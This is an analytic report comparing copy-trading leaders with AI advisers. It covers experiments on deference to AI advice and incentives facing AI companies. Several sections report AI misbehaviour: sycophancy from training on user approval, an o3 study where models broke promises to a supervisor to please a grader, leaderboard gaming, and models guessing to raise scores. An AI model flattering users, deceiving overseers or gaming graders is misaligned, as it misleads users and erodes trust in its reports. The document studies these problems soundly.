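This suggests that some leaders gamble because they enjoy it or believe they will win, and for them the profit share is an additional reward for something they would have done anyway. It doesn't show that putting money at risk makes leaders reckless, because people who are confident in their gambles may be more willing to invest in them. A stake that is small compared with the copiers' money also leaves most of the incentive to gamble in place.

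The two wikifolio studies are compatible, because a leader who wants to attract investors has reason both to sell losing stocks and to buy lottery-like ones. Selling a losing stock improves the page that investors see, and buying a lottery-like one offers a small chance of a jump up the rankings. A portfolio with few losing stocks is therefore weak evidence that its leader is cautious.

On most copy trading platforms, a new copier adds to a leader's audience and income at the same time. Xu and colleagues measured only the effect of a larger audience, and they leave open how pay would change it. In a laboratory experiment that Danbolt and colleagues cite, participants showed a stronger disposition effect when they traded on behalf of others. Responsibility for other people's money might still make some leaders more careful, but this result gives little reason to count on it.

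## How far do people defer to AI advisers?

In recent experiments with language models, the share of people who followed wrong advice ranged from about a fifth to nearly everyone, depending largely on how sure they were of their own answer and whether they found out that the adviser had been wrong before. Consulting an AI system also tended to make people more confident. There is less evidence on whether people treat AI advisers the way copiers treat leaders, particularly on how they choose an AI adviser.

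### When is a high weight of advice too high?

Suppose someone guesses that a used car is worth $8,000, sees an AI system's estimate of $12,000, and settles on $11,000. The person has moved three-quarters of the way toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.75.

Whether 0.75 is too much depends on how accurate the person and the adviser usually are. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate final answer comes from this weight:

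best weight = person's error variance ÷ (person's error variance + adviser's error variance)

A high weight on advice doesn't by itself show overreliance, because the best weight depends on how accurate the person and the AI system are. If the person's errors have a standard deviation of $2,000 and the AI system's have one of $1,000, the variances are 4 million and 1 million, and the best weight on the advice is 0.8. A person who gave it a weight of 0.75 relied on it slightly too little. If the person were the more accurate of the two by the same margin, the best weight would be 0.2, and 0.75 would be far too high.

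Some experiments don't collect a first answer and instead compare people who have an adviser with people who don't. This design is closer to everyday use, but researchers can't tell which people gave up a correct answer.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers used to disagree about whether people trust algorithms too little or too much. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people often stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than human judgment. This became known as algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people tended to prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's, which they called algorithm appreciation.

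Both findings can be true. People may start out trusting an algorithm more than a person and then lose that trust when they see it fail.

Most AI systems in studies from around 2020 predicted a single label, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*. Those studies' results may not apply to language models, which also explain their answers and respond to objections.

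### Adopting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave used puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people solved seven such puzzles in a university laboratory. Two-thirds could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

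People with access to ChatGPT consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without ChatGPT solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, counting puzzles on which they didn't consult it.

The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Wrong advice lowered the share of correct answers by 14 percentage points. If it affected answers only on the 53% of puzzles where people consulted ChatGPT, it led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations. By that estimate, people who adopted a wrong answer would have been correct without the advice only about a third of the time.

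Shaw and Nave call the behavior "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they counted it as surrender whenever someone adopted a wrong answer, even if that person had read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

People with access to ChatGPT also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% among those without it. Their confidence didn't fall detectably as the number of puzzles with wrong advice rose. In a second experiment, a 30-second limit barely changed how often people adopted wrong answers (72%, compared with 75% without a limit), although it made them worse at the puzzles.

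### Fewer people say "I don't know"

An AI adviser can also lead people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

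In some groups, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results of two of the experiments.

| | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
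| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

When no money was at stake, average confidence in Study 2 was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. People requested advice on more than five of the six questions. In a later experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the share of questions people declined to answer still fell from 35% to 1%.

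Having money at stake made people more careful. But if the accuracy figures in the table cover all six questions, people in Study 3 who had money at stake still lost an average of about 36 cents with AI, compared with about 3 cents without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone whose chat assistant is usually right about films has good reason to believe it about a uniform. The researchers also tried several newer models, which often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments therefore show that wrong advice harms people who can't recognize it, but they are weaker evidence that those people were careless.

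The rise in confidence is harder to excuse, although it also appears in research that didn't rely on wrong advice. In one experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people randomly assigned to receive AI advice gained more confidence in themselves than people who got none. In another, where people could decline the advice, those who declined it gained more confidence. The second result may reflect who chose to decline.

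### People also reject good advice

People often don't defer to AI advisers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI adviser was right in 75% of cases. Participants rejected 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its incorrect advice, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. Because the adviser was usually right, rejecting its advice was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

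The participants followed 61% of the AI's wrong advice, but they would have made fewer mistakes by following all of its advice. The AI alone was right in 75% of cases, while the participants were right in at most 64%, even assuming that they found the right answer every time they rejected wrong advice.

### Do people stop following after errors?

People can react to an adviser's errors only if they find out about them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers, and rated how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with a chat adviser and answered those again.

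In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, used a fifth question that the participant was unsure about, and the adviser was right half the time. The third, with 420 students, used the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so switching was always a mistake. The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the last conversation.

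| Adviser's first four answers | Fifth question | Switched, if told the correct answers | Switched, if not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Participant unsure | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | Participant unsure | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | Participant unsure | 61% | 89% |
| All right | Participant sure and correct | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | Participant sure and correct | 21% | 48% |

Among people who weren't told the correct answers, an adviser that had been wrong four times was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

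People who learned the correct answers were less likely to be misled by a bad adviser, but more likely to follow a good one when it made a mistake. After seeing the adviser get four out of four right, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of people who hadn't been told that the adviser was right. Trusting an adviser with a perfect record is reasonable, but it makes people less likely to reject that adviser's next error.

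People often followed the adviser on a question they were unsure about, even when they knew it had been wrong four times. When asked how often it had said incorrect things, they rated it an average of 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, yet 61% switched to its answer. Some of this switching is guesswork, since people who are unsure change their minds easily. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

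The results fit the idea that people start with high trust in AI and lose it when they see errors. If so, algorithm aversion may be less common with chat assistants than in the earlier research, because people who ask about an unfamiliar subject may never find out that the answer was wrong.

The adviser in these experiments was more forceful than an ordinary assistant should be. The researchers told it to persuade people as effectively as possible and allowed it to give false information. In the third experiment, a one-line message stating the adviser's answer persuaded 17% of the participants who received only that, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. A leader on a copy trading platform mostly shows people trades and results, but a chat assistant can argue with them.

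In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they consulted ChatGPT, they adopted 58% of its wrong answers, compared with 80% in the group without rewards or feedback.

However, wrong advice did about as much damage with rewards and feedback as without them. People who received both solved 64% of puzzles without ChatGPT and 46% when it was available and wrong, a drop of 19 points before rounding. In the other group, the share fell from 42% to 31%, or 12 points before rounding. The larger drop with rewards and feedback may be due to chance, since each person attempted only one puzzle without ChatGPT. But the rewards and feedback seem to have made people better at the puzzles in general, not specifically better at resisting bad advice.

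Investors can see their profits and losses, but luck makes this feedback much less reliable than the correct answer to a puzzle. Someone who drops an AI adviser after a bad month may be reading too much into luck, like someone who picks a leader based on one good month. These experiments lasted only one session and offered no rival adviser, so they can't show how long people would keep using an AI adviser that lost them money.

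### Do people choose AI advisers by their record?

Copiers choose among leaders with visible records. In the experiments above, the researchers chose the adviser, so participants could decide only how far to rely on it. The closest evidence to copy trading comes from a fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which 263 people recruited online discussed questions with either GPT-5 or another participant. The adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and everyone learned the correct answers.

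| | Switched, after four right answers | Switched, after two right and two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | 90% | 55% |
| Human adviser | 51% | 45% |

The AI adviser's record made a large difference, while the human adviser's had no detectable effect. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. Participants weren't told which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the AI realized it was an AI.

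This comparison doesn't show that people prefer AI to human experts. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often had to defend an answer they didn't believe, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's.

A short record is fairly informative when questions have definite answers. An adviser guessing between two options has only a 1 in 16 chance of being right four times in a row. Four profitable trades are much weaker evidence of skill. People who learn to trust an AI system's record on factual questions could easily give the same weight to its trading record.

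People may struggle to judge financial advice on its merits. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) compared an AI adviser that tailored its advice to the investor with one that didn't. The tailored advice led to better decisions, but participants could not tell the two advisers apart. An adviser's personality also affected how participants saw it, and could lead them to trust one that gave worse advice. If people can't judge the advice, they may well rely on a ranking or recent profits instead, though the experiment did not test this.

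### Does AI advice make people take more risk?

AI advice can increase or reduce the risk people take, depending on what it recommends. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues studied 400 employees in South Korea who choose the investments in their own workplace pensions. In spring 2024, they divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their choice. The employees could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won, depending on how their portfolio performed in a simulation.

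Half of the participants saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, with 60% in high-risk products. The others saw a cautious one from GPT-4o, with 20% in those products. Both models received the same information, and participants knew only that the recommendation came from an AI system.

The researchers adapted the weight of advice to portfolios. Suppose a saver starts with everything in a savings product. The AI recommends 40% in savings and 60% in a stock fund, but the saver settles on 60% in savings, 20% in the stock fund and 20% in bonds. For each product, multiply the saver's change by the recommended change. Then add up the results and divide by the sum of the squared recommended changes:

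((−40 × −60) + (20 × 60) + (20 × 0)) ÷ (60² + 60²) = 3,600 ÷ 7,200 = 0.5

The saver has made half of the recommended move, even though some of the money went into a product that the AI didn't recommend.

In the experiment, 81% of participants revised their portfolio. The average weight of advice was 0.51 among those who did and 0.41 among all participants. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference.

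| | Gap between the two recommendations | Gap between the two groups' final portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Share in high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points |
| Expected yearly return | 3.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Standard deviation of returns | 6.3 points | 2.1 points |

About a third of the difference in risk between the recommendations carried over into people's choices. The aggressive advice raised expected returns only by adding risk, and it did not detectably change the Sharpe ratio.

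Every participant received advice, so this experiment can't show how much their portfolios would have changed without it. In the Heidelberg experiment on copy trading, many people moved to a riskier asset in the second round without seeing any new information. The gap between the two groups is better evidence of the advice's effect, because participants were randomly assigned to receive different advice.

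The participants still kept a good deal of their original portfolios, sometimes for bad reasons. Of all participants, 27% believed that their first portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who believed this mistakenly moved 14% of the way toward the advice, compared with 26% for everyone else. But they stated this belief after making their final choice, so some may have been justifying that choice.

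A user's risk can also depend on which answer the model happens to give. Choi and colleagues asked each model for a portfolio 100 times with the same prompt and used its most common answer. That answer came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times for GPT-4o.

General-purpose models often recommend less risk than human advisers. In *Financial advice behavior*, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) asked 190 private-banking advisers, ChatGPT and Gemini to choose from seven portfolios of rising risk for ten fictional clients. The human advisers chose an average risk level of 3.68. When the prompt left out details about the human advisers, ChatGPT's average was 0.19 lower and Gemini's was 1.15 lower.

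Baeckström and Matkovskyy estimate that Gemini's cautious advice would cost a client about 49,000 over 20 years for every 100,000 invested, compared with 7,900 for ChatGPT. These figures depend on assumptions about future markets. Baeckström and Matkovskyy also use the human advisers' choices as the standard, although advisers who took more risk themselves tended to recommend more risk.

*AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that the models' recommendations also broadly matched economists' theory of how people should save and invest over their lives. But the advice varied with the user's gender, financial literacy and experience with AI, so two people who defer to the same model may take different amounts of risk.

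People may be more cautious about following AI when the decision is risky. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave customers of a large European savings bank advice from either AI alone or a human adviser working with AI. The customers were more likely to follow the joint advice, especially for riskier investments.

The contrast with copy trading probably comes from how people find an adviser. Leaderboards tend to show copiers the riskiest traders first, whereas people usually use a chat assistant for many other purposes and may never compare its investment results with another assistant's.

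### AI trading agents in late 2026

In May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to the brokerage, and over 150,000 had done so by late September, according to Robinhood (2026). The company then announced its own trading agents and Agent Apps, a service that gives agents data and specialized tools from other companies. Roberts reports that customers can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

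Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026) describes Americans who build their own trading algorithms by "vibe-coding", which means telling an AI system in plain language what the program should do and letting it write the code. *People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments* (Small, 2026) mentions AI agents named Alex, Sarah and Elena that manage real money.

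Customers who use AI agents defer to them to different degrees. A customer who tells an agent to sell a stock if it falls 10% has made the decision, and the agent only carries it out. A customer who tells an agent to find good trades and place them has handed over nearly all the decisions, much as someone who copies another trader does. The number of Robinhood customers who use agents doesn't show how many delegate this much, or how often they overrule an agent.

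It also doesn't show whether agents improve returns. Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026) points out that most people who trade individual stocks lose money or underperform. An agent could therefore earn more than its owner would by picking stocks and still earn less than an index fund. In that case, someone who would otherwise have held the fund would be worse off using the agent.

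Public contests such as Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1, make AI trading more like copy trading by ranking language models on their trading results. Anyone who can see a model's trades can try to copy them, but a contest with few entrants and a short record is a poor way to choose whom to copy. If six models had no skill and luck gave their returns a standard deviation of 40% over the contest, the winner would on average gain about 51% and the last-placed model would lose about 51%. Someone who then started copying the winner should expect to gain nothing, before costs.

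## Do AI advisers and their makers face a leader's incentives?

AI companies face some of a copy trading leader's incentives. They gain when people like their assistant's answers and choose it over its rivals, while users suffer most of the harm from bad advice. The model earns nothing and isn't tracking how many users it has, but companies train it on scores that can favor pleasing or confident answers over correct ones.

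| | Copy trading leader | AI company | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A profit share or fees | Subscriptions, advertising and sales to businesses | Scores during training |
| What earns it | Copiers' gains, or more copiers | People who keep using the product | Answers that users or automated graders rate highly |
| Who bears the loss from bad advice | Mostly the copiers | Mostly the users, though the company may lose customers or face lawsuits | The users |
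| What the audience sees | Recent returns | Rankings and published test results | The answers, but often not how they turned out |

A leader who gains followers can start trading differently the same day, as the traders in the follower experiment did, but a released model does not change as it becomes more popular. User ratings can change the next version only if the company decides to train on them.

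### Training on approval

Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can arise without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several scores that reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

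Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 90 for accuracy and 60 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 70 and 90. Which answer scores higher overall depends on how the two scores are weighted.

| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81 | 76 |
| 50% | 75 | 80 |

With the higher weight, training favors flattery, although users' opinions of the two answers haven't changed.

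OpenAI believes something similar happened in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

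OpenAI also had a chance to stop the release, because some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the model did well on the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it because of those users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It began withdrawing the update within days and promised to block future releases over similar problems even when trial users are pleased.

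Users' approval can mislead a company because people tend to trust agreeable systems more. In a live-chat experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked to a sycophantic model rated it 8% higher on competence and 9% higher on integrity than others rated a less agreeable model. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. Most participants who could choose between response styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. After three weeks of using such a system, people were almost as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family.

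Those studies are about personal advice, and people may want less flattery from a financial adviser. Yet sycophancy can also mislead someone who reasons carefully. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a rational user whose assistant picks examples that fit the user's theory, whereas a random selection would include some that don't.

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain stock always rises after good earnings. If the theory is wrong, the stock rises half the time. The investor asks for examples, and the assistant supplies five in which the stock rose. An investor who takes them for a random sample should raise the chance that the theory is true to 78%. But the assistant could have found five such examples whether or not the theory was true, so they are no evidence for it.

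### Models that side with their grader

A model trained on scores might learn what its designers want, or it might learn to work out what the scoring system rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this second kind of learning in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

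The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader (the automated process that scores answers) rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

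| How often the model broke its promise | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

More training therefore made the model much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. The influence of those preferences also grew on average across 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied by test. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

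The o3 results come from a version that users never received, and they may not apply to a released model with safety training. They also don't show a model seeking popularity, because the grader was an automated process, not an audience. If a company used thumbs-up ratings as the grader, a model this sensitive might learn to flatter people, but Højmark and colleagues didn't test that.

The later version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A company can therefore improve a model's behavior by rewarding the right things. This is harder with advice that a grader can't easily check, because an answer may earn a high score just by looking right.

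### Publishing the best of several versions

Companies also compete for places in public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, users ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. The ranking measures what voters prefer, which may include a flattering tone.

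*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in early 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories.

This resembles a leader who opens several portfolios and closes the losing ones. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much luck could contribute. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. With that margin, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

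Private versions usually differ in quality, so choosing among them can also find a better model. When the researchers submitted two versions of a larger model, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, and some of that gap may have reflected a real difference in quality. A company can therefore learn which version is better by comparing them, whereas a trader who bets both ways on the same price learns nothing about which portfolio will do better next. The published score is still too high, because luck helps decide which version wins.

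It is less clear how much companies gained in practice. Singh and colleagues also simulated the strategy, but their paper gives conflicting figures, with a gain of about 100 points for testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for testing 20 in another. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the Arena.

Access to voters' questions gave companies another advantage. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data helped little on other tasks. Companies with more models on the Arena receive more of this data, and Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the total.

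Singh and colleagues proposed that the Arena publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Their data end in April 2025, so they don't show how the Arena works now.

Not all newer rankings show signs of gaming. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has both public and secret questions. If a company trained its model on the public questions, the model would do better on those. When the firm updated the test in October 2026, it compared 86 models' scores on the two sets and found almost no difference, with scores averaging 0.2 points lower on the public questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This comparison can't detect whether a company tested many versions of a model and released the best.

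### Guessing when wrong answers cost nothing

Many tests give a point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model can therefore raise its score by guessing, just as a leader paid a share of profits can gain from a gamble without sharing copiers' losses. A user who acts on a wrong guess suffers the consequences.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One guesses on the remaining 40 and gets 10 right, while the other declines to answer them.

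| | Guesses | Declines |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 0 |
| Score without a penalty | 70 | 60 |
| Score with one point off for each wrong answer | 40 | 60 |

A penalty reverses the ranking. If a wrong answer costs *c* points and declining costs nothing, guessing pays only when:

chance of being right > c ÷ (1 + c)

Without a penalty, any chance is good enough. A one-point penalty raises the threshold to 50%, and a three-point penalty raises it to 75%.

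AA-Omniscience's main score takes off as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. Artificial Analysis also reports how often each model guesses, which it calls the hallucination rate:

guess rate = wrong answers ÷ all responses that were not fully correct

The responses that were not fully correct include wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The lowest rates Artificial Analysis lists are 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, followed by 8% for LFM3-1.7B. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before answering.

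Claude Fable 5.2 seems to guess far more often. At maximum effort it answered 79% of questions correctly and had a main score of 67, the highest of any model. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of questions incorrectly, which is about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right.

A model that declined every question would have a guess rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. Claude Fable 5.2 has a high rate but still led the ranking, even with the penalty, because it knew so many answers. When it doesn't know something, though, it is more likely to give users a wrong answer than to say that it doesn't know.

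These differences suggest that capable models don't have to guess often. Google could have raised its models' accuracy by letting them guess more, if some of the guesses were right. The results don't show how each company rewarded guessing in training, so the link between scoring and these rates is an inference.

Some rankings now give companies a reason to discourage guessing. In its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding wrong guesses 5%. Of the two models in the example, the one that guesses would earn 7 points from these two parts, and the one that declines would earn 11.

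### Advertising and commissions

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. The ads appear below answers for adults on the free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go, while the more expensive plans have no ads. Advertisers compete in an auction and pay per view or per click, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, which recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. They can also target people likely to take an action such as buying something.

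OpenAI's ad business grew quickly. In August, its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that ad revenue had reached an annual pace of $1 billion. Google is also preparing to put ads in its Gemini app. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) describes a search for an engineering director to develop ads that use clues from several messages to judge what a person might buy. *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) also covers the plan. Its publisher, Search Engine Land, reported the same day that ChatGPT's ad revenue had reached an annual pace of $3 billion.

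Ads could distort advice if an assistant favored companies that pay. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers and that ChatGPT labels them clearly. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the answer and a separate system searches for ads that fit the conversation. An auction then picks the winning ad and sets its price.

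KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026), an article on a marketing site, offers weak support for the promise. It reports that 88% of advertisers were not cited as sources in the answer beside their ad. If advertisers could buy favorable answers, one might expect more of them to be cited. But the figure doesn't show how often the same companies would have been cited without advertising.

Critics doubt that the separation will last. Battelle's *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) points out that OpenAI reserves the right to add new ad formats and objectives. OpenAI's announcement also promises that answers will always remain independent, and the right to add formats does not by itself cancel that promise. But new formats can make ads more persuasive. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test in September 2026 of "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click an ad talk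 to an AI agent that a business sponsors. The Next Web (2026) had warned in April that conversational ads could blur the line between commercial and ordinary content. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation changed more minds than a one-line message, which gives some reason for concern.

Ads give an AI company a reason to keep people talking, even if its answers never favor an advertiser, because each additional conversation is a chance to show more ads. The closest match in copy trading is a ZuluTrade leader, whose pay depends on how much copiers trade, not on how well they do. An AI company funded by ads may want answers that bring people back, including agreeable ones. This is an inference from how the company earns money, and it doesn't show that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to prolong conversations.

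Commissions create a more direct conflict in financial advice. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) describes bank managers, brokers and insurance agents who earn more by recommending products that don't suit their clients. Many robo-advisers avoid this problem by charging a percentage of the money they manage. But they may still favor their own company's funds, which charge further fees, or share revenue with the firms whose products they recommend.

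Some brokers also receive payment for order flow, which is money from trading firms in exchange for customers' orders. Feng and colleagues name Robinhood as an example. Unlike a leader with a profit share, who needs some trades to succeed, such a broker earns more when a customer's AI agent trades more often, even if none of the trades are profitable.

### What pushes the other way

A company with a popular assistant has more reason than most leaders to protect its reputation. Reputation mainly restrains leaders who plan to stay a long time, and many don't plan to. An AI company hopes to keep its customers for years and can't easily start again under another username. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is consistent with concern for its reputation.

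Reputation works best against failures that people notice. Users could see that the updated GPT-4o was flattering them. But someone who is given a wrong fact or a recommendation for a slightly expensive fund may never notice and so have no reason to leave.

OpenAI says that protecting users' trust is its "North Star" and that its measures of trust have remained strong as it expanded advertising. This is evidence that ads haven't driven people away, but much weaker evidence that the advice has stayed good, because people can trust a sycophantic system more than a candid one.

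Subscriptions reduce a company's dependence on advertisers, and OpenAI also earns money from businesses and software developers. Customers who check an assistant's work are likely to reward accuracy, since they can cancel if they find errors. Subscribers who use an assistant for personal advice may instead stay because it is pleasant to talk to. Lawsuits can make a company pay for some of the harm its advice causes, but the model bears none of that cost.

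### Does advice get worse as the audience grows?

None of the sycophancy, grader and leaderboard studies described above varied the number of people using a model, so they can't show whether a growing audience makes advice worse. The follower experiment could test this for traders.

Recent trends show no sign of a general decline in factual accuracy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and more than 1.2 billion by October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. A year later, the best model gave more than six correct answers for every wrong one. But better technology could have masked any harm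 caused by having a larger audience, and factual accuracy is only one part of good advice.

To test how user approval affects advice, a company could train several copies of one model, giving user ratings a different weight in each. Experts would then judge the advice without knowing which copy wrote it. If the copies trained more heavily on ratings gave worse advice, the ratings would be the likely cause.

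The effect of advertising is harder to isolate. OpenAI introduced ads country by country, so researchers could ask the same questions in countries with and without ads and see whether the answers favored advertisers. But if the company changed the model everywhere to keep people talking, the comparison wouldn't show it, because the answers would change in both groups of countries.

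## When is it right to defer, and where does the comparison fail?

Deferring makes sense when an adviser is more accurate than the person on the kind of question being asked and the person can't reliably spot its mistakes. Copiers rarely have good grounds for believing this about the traders they copy, but users of AI often do, because researchers can measure an AI system's accuracy on many tasks. In several studies, people who overrode a more accurate system made their decisions worse.

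### When two opinions differ

Suppose an adviser and a person answer the same yes-or-no questions. The adviser is right with probability p, the person is right with probability q, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

chance that the adviser is right = p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

If the adviser is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, then out of 100 questions, only the adviser is right on 27 and only the person is right on 7. The adviser is therefore right in 79% of their disagreements. If the adviser's accuracy drops to 55%, the adviser is right in 34% of them, and the person should keep their own answer.

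An adviser may be accurate on some questions and poor on others. Suppose half the questions are routine, and the adviser gets 90% of them right. The other half are unusual, and it gets 55% right. The person gets 70% of each kind right.

| Policy | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Always keep one's own answer | 70% |
| Always follow the adviser | 72.5% |
| Follow on routine questions only | 80% |

Someone who guessed which questions were routine would answer about 71% of them all correctly, slightly worse than following the advice every time. Using judgment does better than always following only if the person correctly identifies more than 57% of the routine questions and more than 57% of the others.

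The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a doctor suspects cancer and an AI system doesn't, a 21% chance that the doctor is right may be enough reason to do an inexpensive scan.

### When the errors overlap

A doctor and an AI system that look at the same blurred X-ray may make the same mistake. Suppose their accuracy stays at 70% and 90%, but they are both wrong on 8 questions in 100 instead of 3.

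| Out of 100 questions | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 68 |
| Only the adviser right | 27 | 22 |
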